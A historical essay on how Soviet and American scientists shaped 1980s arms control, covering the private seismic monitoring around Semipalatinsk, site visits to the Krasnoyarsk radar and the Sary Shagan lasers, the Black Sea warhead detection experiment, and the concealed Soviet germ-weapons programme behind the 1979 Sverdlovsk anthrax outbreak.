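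In 1984 a committee group led by Sagdeev and Kokoshin also advised the Soviet government to make an "asymmetric response" to SDI, defeating the American system with cheap countermeasures instead of building a Soviet copy. The laser stations the Reagan administration was promoting would be huge and therefore easy to attack. A defender would also struggle to tell lightweight decoys from real warheads in space, where there is no air to slow light objects down. The attacker could therefore add decoys for much less than the defender would spend dealing with them.

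The group worked from descriptions in American magazines and its own rough calculations, and published the results as a book. Soviet scientists had never openly discussed future weapons in this way. Some citizens wrote letters demanding that the authorities prosecute the committee for revealing how the country would defeat the American system.

Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984, three months before Gorbachev became Soviet leader, and then became one of his close advisers. In September 1985 Gorbachev told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years the Soviet government ended most of its own missile defence programmes. Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible". He thought the committee mattered more because it had helped persuade Gorbachev not to compete, so supporters of SDI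 could no longer argue convincingly that the Soviet Union would deploy such defences first. But Brezhnev's government had rejected Chelomey's plan before the committee existed, so the committee's advice probably strengthened an existing policy rather than created a new one.

### The seismic agreement of 1986

On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, and the Reagan administration still maintained that nobody could verify a ban on them. The administration also wanted to test new warheads.

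Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that autumn and suggested that a private group could verify the Soviet moratorium, since the American government would not. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea, and in early 1986 he wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev asking permission to set up seismic stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the proposal unacceptable, and Cochran was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised him to try the academy instead. At a meeting in Virginia that March, a Soviet delegation led by Sagdeev welcomed the idea.

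Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow in May, where foreign participants presented three plans. An international group of legislators would go ahead with its plan only if the United States joined the moratorium. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey needed his government's support for his plan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) could start at once with private money. Velikhov consulted the Soviet government over a weekend, and on 28 May he signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

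The Soviet military strongly opposed the project. Hoffman, who obtained documents kept by a Central Committee staff member, reports in *The Glasnost tours* (2010) that, to satisfy the military, the agreement required the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. Members of the Politburo also objected to opening the country without an equivalent American step. In the project's best-known story, Gorbachev wondered after a Politburo meeting whether to let it continue, and Velikhov replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Velikhov told this story to von Hippel, who recounts it in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013). Velikhov's 1989 article gives a tamer version, in which the Soviet side was so sure of approval that it let the Americans start a week before final permission came.

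The Central Committee's surviving decision, *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), makes the project look less like a surprise to the leadership. It is dated 9 July, the day the Americans began to set up their first station. It accepts a memo of 25 June from six senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and Efim Slavsky, the minister who had once dismissed Sakharov's objections to testing. These officials had therefore considered the project two weeks before the equipment was in place and could have stopped it. Velikhov's speed may still have helped, since expelling the Americans would have embarrassed the government. The resolution also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations.

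The seismologists put their stations near Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, three towns in Kazakhstan. The stations formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, 200 to 300 kilometres away, although American participants sometimes gave shorter distances. Pairs of American scientists would take turns living there for a year, according to Papers Past's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. They could not enter the test site. In 1987 the team replaced its portable instruments with more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less surface noise.

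Soviet seismologists had more trouble in the United States. In November 1986 the State Department refused to let three of them enter Nevada, so they had to choose their sites from material that American colleagues supplied (Amramina and Pilipenko 2018, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний*, a history that draws on interviews with participants). The Nevada stations opened in early 1988. Velikhov wrote that permission came only after two leading opponents had left the Pentagon.

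### Hiding a nuclear test in a cavern

A seismic station has to pick up a small explosion and distinguish it from an earthquake or a mining blast. One way is to look at higher frequencies, because an explosion produces relatively more of them than an earthquake. On 14 September 1979, a seismic array in Norway recorded a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, about 4,000 kilometres away, during an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake hid the explosion at low frequencies, but the explosion stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Von Hippel showed this record to Gorbachev in July 1986.

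Opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide a test in a huge cavern deep underground. A bomb exploded in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavern, the hot gas spreads out first and pushes on the walls more gently. According to the participants' account in Physics Today, these opponents claimed that a cavern could weaken the signal 300-fold. A 30-kiloton test, about twice the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would then look like a 0.1-kiloton explosion, which is within the range of industrial blasts.

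Both countries had tried this, and neither came close to a 300-fold reduction. Amramina and Pilipenko report that an American experiment in a Mississippi salt mine in 1966 weakened the signal about 60 times at low frequencies, and less at high ones. A Soviet experiment in 1976 weakened it about 30 times. They also report that three stations at these distances could reliably record explosions down to about ten tons (0.01 kilotons). The table shows how much depends on the muffling factor, assuming the signal's strength is roughly proportional to the size of the explosion.

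| Muffling | Apparent size of a 30-kiloton test | Largest test that would look smaller than 0.01 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 300-fold, as opponents of a ban claimed | 0.1 kilotons | 3 kilotons |
| 60-fold, as in the American experiment | 0.5 kilotons | 0.6 kilotons |
| 30-fold, as in the Soviet experiment | 1 kiloton | 0.3 kilotons |

With stations this close, a 30-kiloton test would be detectable even if its signal were reduced 300-fold. Digging the cavern in secret would also be very hard. The Soviet experiment set off about 8 kilotons in a cavern 38 metres in radius, which an earlier nuclear explosion had created. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, a 30-kiloton test would need a cavern with a radius of 38 × (30 ÷ 8)^(1/3), or about 59 metres.

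These figures apply to the area around a known test site. A government that wanted to cheat could test in a cavern far from the three stations, so monitoring a complete ban would require a network across the whole country. Identifying the cause of a signal is also harder than detecting it, because a heavily muffled test might resemble one of the many blasts at mines and quarries.

To check how sensitive the stations were, the scientists set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons. A 10-ton explosion was detectable at 650 kilometres in the Soviet Union but at only 300 kilometres in the United States, because the rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better. This difference also mattered in a dispute over a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But an explosion at Semipalatinsk produced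 waves more than twice as large as an equal explosion in Nevada, so estimates based on Nevada made Soviet tests look larger than they were. In 1988 specialists from both countries measured nuclear explosions at both sites with instruments close to the bomb. Seismologists on both sides concluded that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk had never exceeded the limit.

Most of the seismologists whom Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed said that specialists had already known nearly all of this. The project's main achievement was to show it to politicians and the public. Soviet readers had been especially badly informed because censors cut articles about the alleged violations out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union. In June 1990 the two governments added a protocol to the 1974 treaty, allowing inspections at test sites and the use of three seismic stations in the country conducting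 the test.

### The House vote and the return to testing

Representative Edward Markey showed the project's first seismogram to the House of Representatives on 8 August 1986. The House then voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union continued its moratorium. *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an obituary of Velikhov, credits the monitoring project with reviving support for a test ban. The timing supports this claim, and Markey clearly thought the seismogram would persuade people, but it is not known how many votes it changed. The Chernobyl nuclear accident that April had also made Gorbachev's appeals more convincing.

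The Senate did not agree to the measure. The House passed a similar one every year, but Congress did not force an end to American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The law still allowed up to 15 tests for safety or reliability. In May 1993 von Hippel and two other physicists discussed these tests with the Department of Energy and the heads of its weapons laboratories, and the energy secretary then decided that none was necessary. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it has not entered into force because the United States and eight other countries have yet to ratify it.

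The secret draft *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee Resolution* (1986) laid out plans to announce in December that the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests would expire. It gave the defence ministry and a military-industrial commission a week to propose tests for 1987. In February 1987, after a pause of 19 months, the Soviet Union exploded a device of less than 20 kilotons at Semipalatinsk, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A-Test Not Part of Series*. The agreement required the American instruments to be off during Soviet tests. The stations could therefore help show that the Soviet Union was keeping to its moratorium, but they could not measure its nuclear explosions after testing resumed.

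### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only at its edges, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could be more useful for guiding interceptors. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, and the Reagan administration called it a violation.

The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Velikhov repeated this in a television interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), and said the radar could not even serve for early warning. This was false, and in December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, admitted in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty. Velikhov may have believed what he said, but he was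 repeating a government statement he was not free to contradict in public.

Gorbachev was promoting glasnost, or openness, and in September 1987 Velikhov got permission to take three congressmen, Cochran and several journalists to the radar site. They took more than 1,000 photographs, and nobody interfered. The visitors saw that the radar had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long for directing interceptors. Evangelista notes that the experts in the group also found it implausible that the radar was meant to track space objects, as the Soviets claimed. They thought it was best suited to early warning.

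The visit therefore weakened both the American claim that the radar was part of a nationwide missile defence and the explanation Velikhov had given a year earlier for the Soviet side. An early-warning radar in that place still violated the treaty, so the legal dispute remained unresolved. In November 1987 five senior Soviet officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memo that suggested asking for American concessions in return for action on the radar. Shevardnadze did not admit the violation in public until 1989. He told the Soviet legislature that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, though he had signed the memo two years before. The government then began to tear the radar down.

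### The lasers at Sary Shagan

In a 1985 booklet, the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. The booklet included a drawing of a building at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan, with a laser beam rising from its roof. In February 1987, Velikhov proposed that Gorbachev use that month's scientists' forum in Moscow to invite foreigners to see the site for themselves.

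Central Committee staff advised against Velikhov's proposal to show Soviet lasers to visitors. Their memo, *Reference Note on the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (National Security Archive), compared one of the lasers to "a museum item". They expected visitors to conclude either that Soviet technology was extremely backward or that the government was hiding its best equipment. They also asked why the Soviet Union should prove that it lacked a weapon that might counter SDI. The CPSU Central Committee's *About the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov* (1987) records that the proposal was rejected on 12 February, five days after Velikhov wrote.

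He obtained permission two years later, and a group of ten Americans spent about three hours there on 8 July 1989. They found 19 ruby lasers with a combined average power of about 100 watts, and a 20-kilowatt carbon-dioxide laser that lost most of its power before the beam left the building. By comparison, the United States had a laser of about two megawatts at its own test range. Engineers at the site said they had failed to track even a satellite fitted with a special reflector. When the visitors showed their pictures to experts from American weapons laboratories, one called the equipment "toys".

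American intelligence experts confirmed from the photographs that this was the building in the Pentagon's drawing, so the claim about that building was wrong. The visitors could not say what was happening elsewhere. They had no laser specialist with them because final confirmation of the visit had come so late. CIA analysts told them afterwards that there might be a second laser facility at Sary Shagan. The 1987 staff memo gives this suspicion some support. It mentions Gamma, a project for defence against objects in space, with an experimental module due at the range by 1991.

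### A warhead on the Black Sea

The Soviet government wanted the planned strategic arms treaty to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships. American negotiators replied that inspectors could not tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without being too intrusive. In 1988 Velikhov and Cochran agreed to test whether radiation detectors could do it.

Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a nuclear warhead. One academician claimed that it could do so from kilometres away, and Sagdeev wanted to show that this was wrong. He and von Hippel led a joint study that estimated a range of tens of metres for an unshielded warhead. The range is short mainly because radiation spreads out in all directions, so the number of particles reaching a detector falls with the square of the distance. At one kilometre, a detector receives less than a thousandth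 of what it would at 30 metres, even if the air absorbs nothing.

The experiment took place on 5 July 1989 on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta with one nuclear missile in its launch tubes. The US Navy had opposed the experiment, fearing that Soviet inspectors would ask to visit American ships. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Yuli Khariton, the senior Soviet weapons designer, objected strongly to supplying a warhead, and that Gorbachev overruled him.

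Cochran's team held a detector about 70 centimetres from the warhead and measured its gamma rays. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they collected about 24 minutes of data by adding periods of "setup" and calibration. The measurements revealed plutonium and traces showing that the uranium had once been in a reactor. Fetter and von Hippel (1990) published a summary alongside the Soviet results.

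The more surprising result came from a Soviet helicopter carrying a detector for the neutrons that plutonium-240 gives off when its atoms split spontaneously. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the detector as a system for use from ships. At 30 metres the signal was eight standard deviations above the background, far too high to be chance, and the helicopter could still detect the warhead at about 70 metres. Soviet scientists later told their visitors that the navy had flown the system past American warships to count the warheads on board. Von Hippel was sceptical until he saw photographs of American sailors waving at the helicopter.

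Two of the other Soviet detectors failed to find the warhead. Scientists from both countries agreed that shielding, a nearby reactor or different nuclear materials could hide a warhead. They had shown that a detector could find an unshielded warhead whose owner was cooperating, which is much easier than finding one that a government wants to hide. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentions the experiment when discussing how anyone could prove that a satellite carries a warhead.

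The experiment also left open how much secret information such measurements give away. Cochran's team concluded that a short measurement would not reveal a warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. Specialists at the Livermore laboratory in California compared the published data with a library of American designs, and Cochran heard that they had worked out the general type of the warhead. He thought this did no harm to Soviet security, but a weapons designer might reasonably worry about what a longer measurement would show.

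American policy hardly changed at first. Five months after the experiment, General Colin Powell, the head of the US armed forces, wrote to Cochran that nobody had found an effective way to verify limits on naval nuclear weapons. The 1991 treaty did not limit sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, although the two governments separately made a political promise to deploy no more than 880 each. That autumn Presidents Bush and Gorbachev ordered these missiles off their ships and submarines without any joint verification. The beginning of the Soviet Union's disintegration probably contributed more to this decision than detection technology did.

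### The paradox of state strength

Evangelista's paradox of state strength is that foreign scientists and their Soviet partners achieved more in the closed system of the 1980s than in the looser one that followed. Outsiders have few ways to influence a centralised state, but if one of its few decision-makers accepts an idea, the rest of the state has to carry it out.

The Soviet foreign ministry's refusal nearly ended the seismic project, but once Velikhov had won Gorbachev over, even the military had to cooperate. Most senior officials in Washington disliked the project but had little effect on it, because lower-ranking officials handled the applications under ordinary rules. Permission to export sensitive equipment was fairly easy to get, while routine visas for Soviet scientists caused trouble.

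After 1989, legislators, regional leaders and ministries in Moscow gained more independent power. Scientists who favoured disarmament could speak freely to all of them, but so could their opponents, and some American supporters of missile defence looked for partners in Russia. Velikhov's group lost influence, while American colleagues such as Cochran and von Hippel gained it under President Clinton.

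In December 1986 the Soviet leadership decided to resume nuclear testing, although Velikhov supported the moratorium and had as much access as any scientist could hope for. The United States had refused to stop testing, and the Soviet military wanted to resume. The decision passed down through the same channels as the earlier approval of the seismic stations, and the propaganda department was again ordered to promote it. Velikhov had no independent parliament to appeal to. A centralised state carries out a leader's change of mind as efficiently as the original policy, so scientists who depend on one leader can lose their gains quickly.

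The last Soviet nuclear test took place in October 1990, when the state was much less centralised. By then a mass movement in Kazakhstan was campaigning to close the Semipalatinsk test site, and regional leaders in Arkhangelsk had protested against testing in the Arctic. Military officers in the new legislature argued for more tests as long as the Americans continued theirs. Openness probably helped to end testing, but the pressure came from the public rather than from a few scientists with access to the leader.

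Another exception was a uranium deal. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, a weapons physicist and then a deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting uranium from surplus Soviet warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. From 1993 to 2013, Russia converted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from roughly 20,000 warheads and earned about 17 billion dollars. Evidently, a foreign scientist's idea could still become policy in 1990s Russia, at least when it brought in money the government badly needed.

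### Gorbachev's aims and Soviet economic weakness

Most of this history comes from people who took part in it, including von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran. Soviet documents confirm important parts of their accounts, such as the approval of the seismic stations and the first refusal to open Sary Shagan. The documents are less useful for judging whether Soviet policy would have been different without the scientists.

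Gorbachev had his own reasons for openness. He announced the moratorium before Velikhov proposed private monitoring, and the project gave him a way to show Americans that he was serious. Von Hippel knew that Soviet reformers were using him to lend foreign support to their proposals. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that both governments used the idea of strategic stability to advance competing aims in arms control, rather than cooperating on the basis of a shared theory. On that view, leaders chose scientific arguments for their usefulness.

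Economic weakness gave the Soviet leadership another reason for restraint. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but have given much less attention to the country's material problems. Their argument fits missile defence well. A government short of money would prefer cheap countermeasures over building its own version of SDI, and many advisers could have recommended that choice.

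The wish to save money explains the site visits less well, because they saved almost nothing. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, suggested that Moscow accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than the United States would. Evangelista answers that the Soviet Union opened the Krasnoyarsk radar and the lasers at Sary Shagan without asking to inspect anything in return. Gorbachev's wish to appear trustworthy explains these visits better, but Velikhov chose the places, found American partners and asked again after the Central Committee had refused him. He probably influenced how the Soviet Union showed its openness more than whether it became more open.

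The participants accept that they depended on a leader who wanted change. In Physics Today in 2026, they concede that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. They add that few people in 1985 predicted Gorbachev's reforms.

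## Soviet biologists and the concealed germ-weapons programme, 1972–1994

While Soviet physicists were letting Americans place seismometers around a nuclear test site, Soviet biologists were discussing germ weapons with other American scientists. The biologists opened no weapons laboratories, but they and their medical colleagues offered assurances, the most important of which were false. They blamed infected meat for a deadly anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and several eminent Americans found this explanation convincing. They also gave no hint that their government was running a huge weapons programme in breach of a treaty.

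### A treaty without inspections

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped persuade him, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States, as the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

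The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. Useful inspections would have been hard to design. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who had advised the American government during the negotiations, later pointed out to Soviet colleagues that medical research needs almost the same tools, training and knowledge as weapons work. Seismic monitoring can detect a nuclear explosion whatever its purpose, but inspectors who found a tank of microbes might need to know why someone was growing them to tell whether it was legal.

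The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that nearly 50 institutes and plants worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. The organisations providing cover included the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation created in 1973.

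The programme's best-connected scientific supporter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the academy and director of its Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow. Defectors and historians later credited him with persuading Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that genetics made biological weapons worth a large new investment. In 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that he had directed the creation of three laboratories to study military uses of genetics, and ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* repeats the allegation. If the later accounts are right, Ovchinnikov promoted weapons using the same kind of access to the leadership that Aleksandr Topchiev and Evgeny Velikhov, through their own rank in the academy, used to present arms-control proposals.

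### The puzzle of the six-week epidemic

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a major germ accident in the Soviet Union. Early the next year, according to the National Security Archive, it added that an explosion at a secret military site near Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, had released anthrax spores. Anthrax mainly affects livestock, but people can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or, rarely, by inhaling spores. Soviet journals soon published articles saying that anthrax had broken out among animals south of the city and spread to people who ate contaminated meat or handled sick animals.

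The CIA brought in Meselson as a consultant in the spring of 1980. Its working group suspected a leak, but new patients had reportedly fallen ill nearly every day for about six weeks. Medical textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of only a few days, and a cloud of spores soon drifts away, so everyone it infected should have fallen ill within about a week. The group therefore proposed a second wave of infection, in which spores settled on the ground, cattle ate them and people ate the cattle. That would have caused many cases of intestinal anthrax, but the CIA's informants had reported none.

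Meselson told Congress that April that he could not make sense of the leak or the Soviet explanation, and that the United States had every right to ask for more information. He recounts this in a letter to the journalist William Broad, who had sent him a draft about biological weapons (Meselson 2001, *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*).

### The physicians' account, 1986–1988

From 1983, Meselson asked Soviet officials to let independent scientists investigate in Sverdlovsk. Martin Kaplan of Pugwash pressed them on his behalf. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a refusal from a Soviet academician in May 1986. That August the health ministry instead invited Meselson to Moscow, where four doctors and health officials briefed him for three days.

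In October a CISAC group led by Lederberg heard the same story at Ovchinnikov's institute. Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious-disease specialist who had gone to Sverdlovsk to treat the victims, lectured for two hours and showed slides of the autopsies. He pointed out damage to the tongue and stomach, where he believed the infection had started. He told Lederberg that he had once seen inhaled anthrax in Albania, and that its typical lung damage was missing in Sverdlovsk. But he could not explain why so few of the people who had presumably eaten the meat became ill.

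In private notes written days later, Lederberg (1986) said he was "left in very little doubt" that the doctors had described an epidemic of intestinal anthrax from their own experience. He thought it would be very imprudent for the United States to keep citing the outbreak as evidence of a treaty violation. He also wrote that the doctors' evidence did not address what the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk was doing, and he wanted an inspection. The distinction was sensible, but if the United States had followed his advice, it would have stopped using the best public evidence against the laboratory.

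Two of the Soviet physicians repeated their account in the United States in 1988, at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and said that all 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson put American anthrax and public-health experts on the platform to question them and invited intelligence analysts and army specialists to attend.

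The account seemed plausible because it came from doctors who had treated the patients, anthrax was common in the region, and animals really had died. It also explained why the epidemic lasted six weeks, since infected meat could have stayed on sale. In May 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that "the burden of the evidence available" pointed to infected meat, and he again called for a visit to Sverdlovsk. He later objected when Broad quoted this without the word "available". The word matters, but nearly all the new evidence had come from doctors whom the Soviet authorities had chosen to present it.

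### What the CISAC talks revealed

The academies' biological weapons groups met four times between 1986 and 1989. According to minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986), participants at the first meeting quickly agreed that biological weapons had no rational military use for a superpower. A Soviet political scientist said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. John Steinbruner, an American political scientist, called the problem "almost entirely in the future". Lederberg mentioned Soviet facilities rumoured to work on weapons, but got little concrete response.

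Some of the Soviet delegates said privately that they had first learned about Sverdlovsk and the treaty's recent review conference in briefings for this meeting. In Washington in May 1988, Sergei Prozorovskiy, who headed a leading epidemiology institute, admitted that the Soviet authorities had suppressed and distorted health statistics (National Academy of Sciences, 1988). His admission might have prompted more doubt about a story that relied on Soviet health officials. The Soviet visitors also toured part of the US Army's main laboratory for research on dangerous infections and promised to try to arrange a visit in return.

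The groups worked seriously on verification. In London in April 1989, Steinbruner proposed limits on the quantities of dangerous microbes that a country could hold. The virologist Alexis Shelokov said that useful inspections would require site plans, staff lists and publications in advance, as well as interviews with employees at all levels, according to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1989). When the groups met again in Moscow that October, a Soviet army colonel, K. Rayevskiy, complained that the American limits were too generous, since by his estimate they would permit 500 tons of anthrax. The Soviet Union had a factory in Kazakhstan that was ready to make tons of it on Moscow's orders. Rayevskiy may not have known this, and nobody could have told from his objection whether he did.

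The promised visit took place on 7 October 1989 at the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad, after the Soviet chief of the general staff approved it at the last minute. The director told the Americans that his institute did no classified work, and they toured several laboratories, which they found primitive. The visit fell well short of the inspection Shelokov had described (National Academy of Sciences minutes, 1989). More seriously, the Soviet authorities had chosen the building. Elsewhere in the same city, a Biopreparat institute was working on weapons, and its director defected to Britain before the end of the month.

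### The defectors and the cover-up

The director was Vladimir Pasechnik, a physicist by training who had been given his own institute in the mid-1970s. He gave the West its first inside view of Biopreparat, describing a network of secret laboratories that used genetic engineering. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account, according to the obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected*.

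Soviet leaders realised that Pasechnik could expose them and discussed what to admit. Hoffman (2010) published the internal documents in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In December 1989 the leaders decided to keep saying that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was natural. In January the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States, but it backed down when the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said.

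The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Western experts visited some of the facilities in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before.

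One defector disclosed what three years of talks between the academies had failed to uncover. Another obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, reports Alibek's claim that Pasechnik's revelations prompted Gorbachev to end the programme. The revelations did lead to the protest and the visits, but whether the programme ended is less clear, since officials went on concealing it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

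### Mapping the victims against the wind

Boris Yeltsin ran the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the 1979 epidemic. Late in 1991, as Russian president, he ordered his counsellor for ecology and health, Alexei Yablokov, to find out what had caused it. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his committee on biological and chemical disarmament later expressed doubt about that explanation.

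Meselson's team began work in the city that June, returned in August 1993 and published its results in *Science* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers reconstructed them from gravestones, autopsy notes, some surviving hospital papers and a government list of 68 dead whose families were to receive compensation. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead. In all, the team gathered details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

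The researchers then worked out where the victims had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 victims, and generally placed daytime workers at work and the others at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory, to the edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, bringing the total to 60, or 91 per cent.

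Army reservists helped to establish the date. Five victims who lived and worked outside the affected area had attended classes at a base inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, weather records from the city's airport showed wind blowing along the strip only on 2 April. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the observations showed wind from that direction. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

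The last recorded victim fell ill on 15 May, 43 days after exposure if all the victims inhaled spores on 2 April. The disease could therefore take much longer to appear than the textbook estimates, and a single cloud could explain the six-week epidemic.

| Evidence | Infected meat | A release of spores on 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| People fell ill over six weeks | Expected if the meat stayed on sale | Seemed impossible until the study showed how long the disease could take |
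| Victims were concentrated in a narrow strip | No obvious reason | Expected downwind |
| Animals died in villages along the same line | Could explain the source of the meat, but not the line | Expected downwind |
| Autopsies pointed to inhaled anthrax | Contradicts it | Expected |

Before 1992 the Americans had reliable information only about the first of these, which favoured the meat story. They eventually obtained the wind records from an archive in Colorado, so they could probably have checked them years earlier. But without the victims' addresses, they could not have used the records to work out where the spores had come from.

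The study showed that the spores came from Compound 19, but not what the laboratory was making. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak. The evidence for a weapons programme comes mainly from the defectors. According to Alibek, the leak happened because workers forgot to replace an exhaust filter.

### Who lied, who did not know and who could not speak

The clearest proof of lying is against politicians such as Shevardnadze, because documents show what they knew when they spoke. Proof that scientists lied is harder to find. Ovchinnikov must have known about the programme if he helped to start it, but he was abroad when Lederberg's group visited his institute in 1986, so his staff received the visitors and he did not have to answer their questions.

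Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk with Nikiforov, probably did not know. She told Lederberg that she first learned how the epidemic had supposedly spread, and that it was politically sensitive, when she heard a colleague brief Meselson in August 1986. She later co-wrote the *Science* study that disproved the official story. At the 1986 meeting the virologist Sergei Drozdov said he was glad to learn that the convention existed, which suggests how little some delegates knew.

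Others knew but could not safely speak. The pathologists who performed the autopsies in Sverdlovsk had evidence of inhaled anthrax in their notes, but published it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pasechnik also kept quiet until he defected. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* reports that he understood his laboratory's purpose once it was running. But according to The Spectator (1993), he learned only after defecting that the work broke a treaty. Both accounts could be true, though a defector has reason to play down what he knew.

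Nikiforov's honesty is the hardest to judge. He was an experienced doctor, and the later autopsy study contradicted what he had said about the victims' lungs. He may have lied, or believed the official explanation and interpreted the slides to fit it.

Lederberg spent several hours with Nikiforov and Yampolskaya and concluded that they had told him all they knew. He may well have been right about Yampolskaya, but she had cared for patients and had no first-hand knowledge of how they became infected, so she could be honest and the story still be false. Soviet officials chose who would meet the Americans, and an honest doctor who had seen only part of the evidence could be more convincing than one who was lying.

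There were other signs that something was wrong. The defence ministry's representative said nothing at the 1986 meeting, which the Soviet side videotaped, and the doctors did not have the detailed case records. Above all, the authorities kept refusing to let outsiders visit Sverdlovsk. But a closed state also hides things that are harmless or merely embarrassing. The Central Committee, for example, had at first refused to show foreigners the weak lasers at Sary Shagan.

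A foreign colleague therefore had little chance of telling the three kinds of participant apart by talking to them. A careful visitor could still have reported that the doctors seemed sincere and that nobody had checked their story. Lederberg came close to this by listing survivors, bereaved families and local doctors as people to interview, but he gave his advice about the epidemic before anyone had interviewed them. Guillemin later directed such interviews.

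### Whether personal contacts opened Sverdlovsk

Defenders of the talks can reply that personal contacts later helped Meselson investigate. Yablokov and Evgeny Sverdlov, a molecular biologist from Ovchinnikov's institute, were in the Soviet delegation to Washington in May 1988, when Meselson attended as an observer. Yablokov (1992) wrote to the head of the Sverdlovsk regional administration to request help for the American team. He mentioned Meselson's role in Pugwash and long work with Russian scientists on controlling biological weapons, and sent a copy of the letter to Sverdlov.

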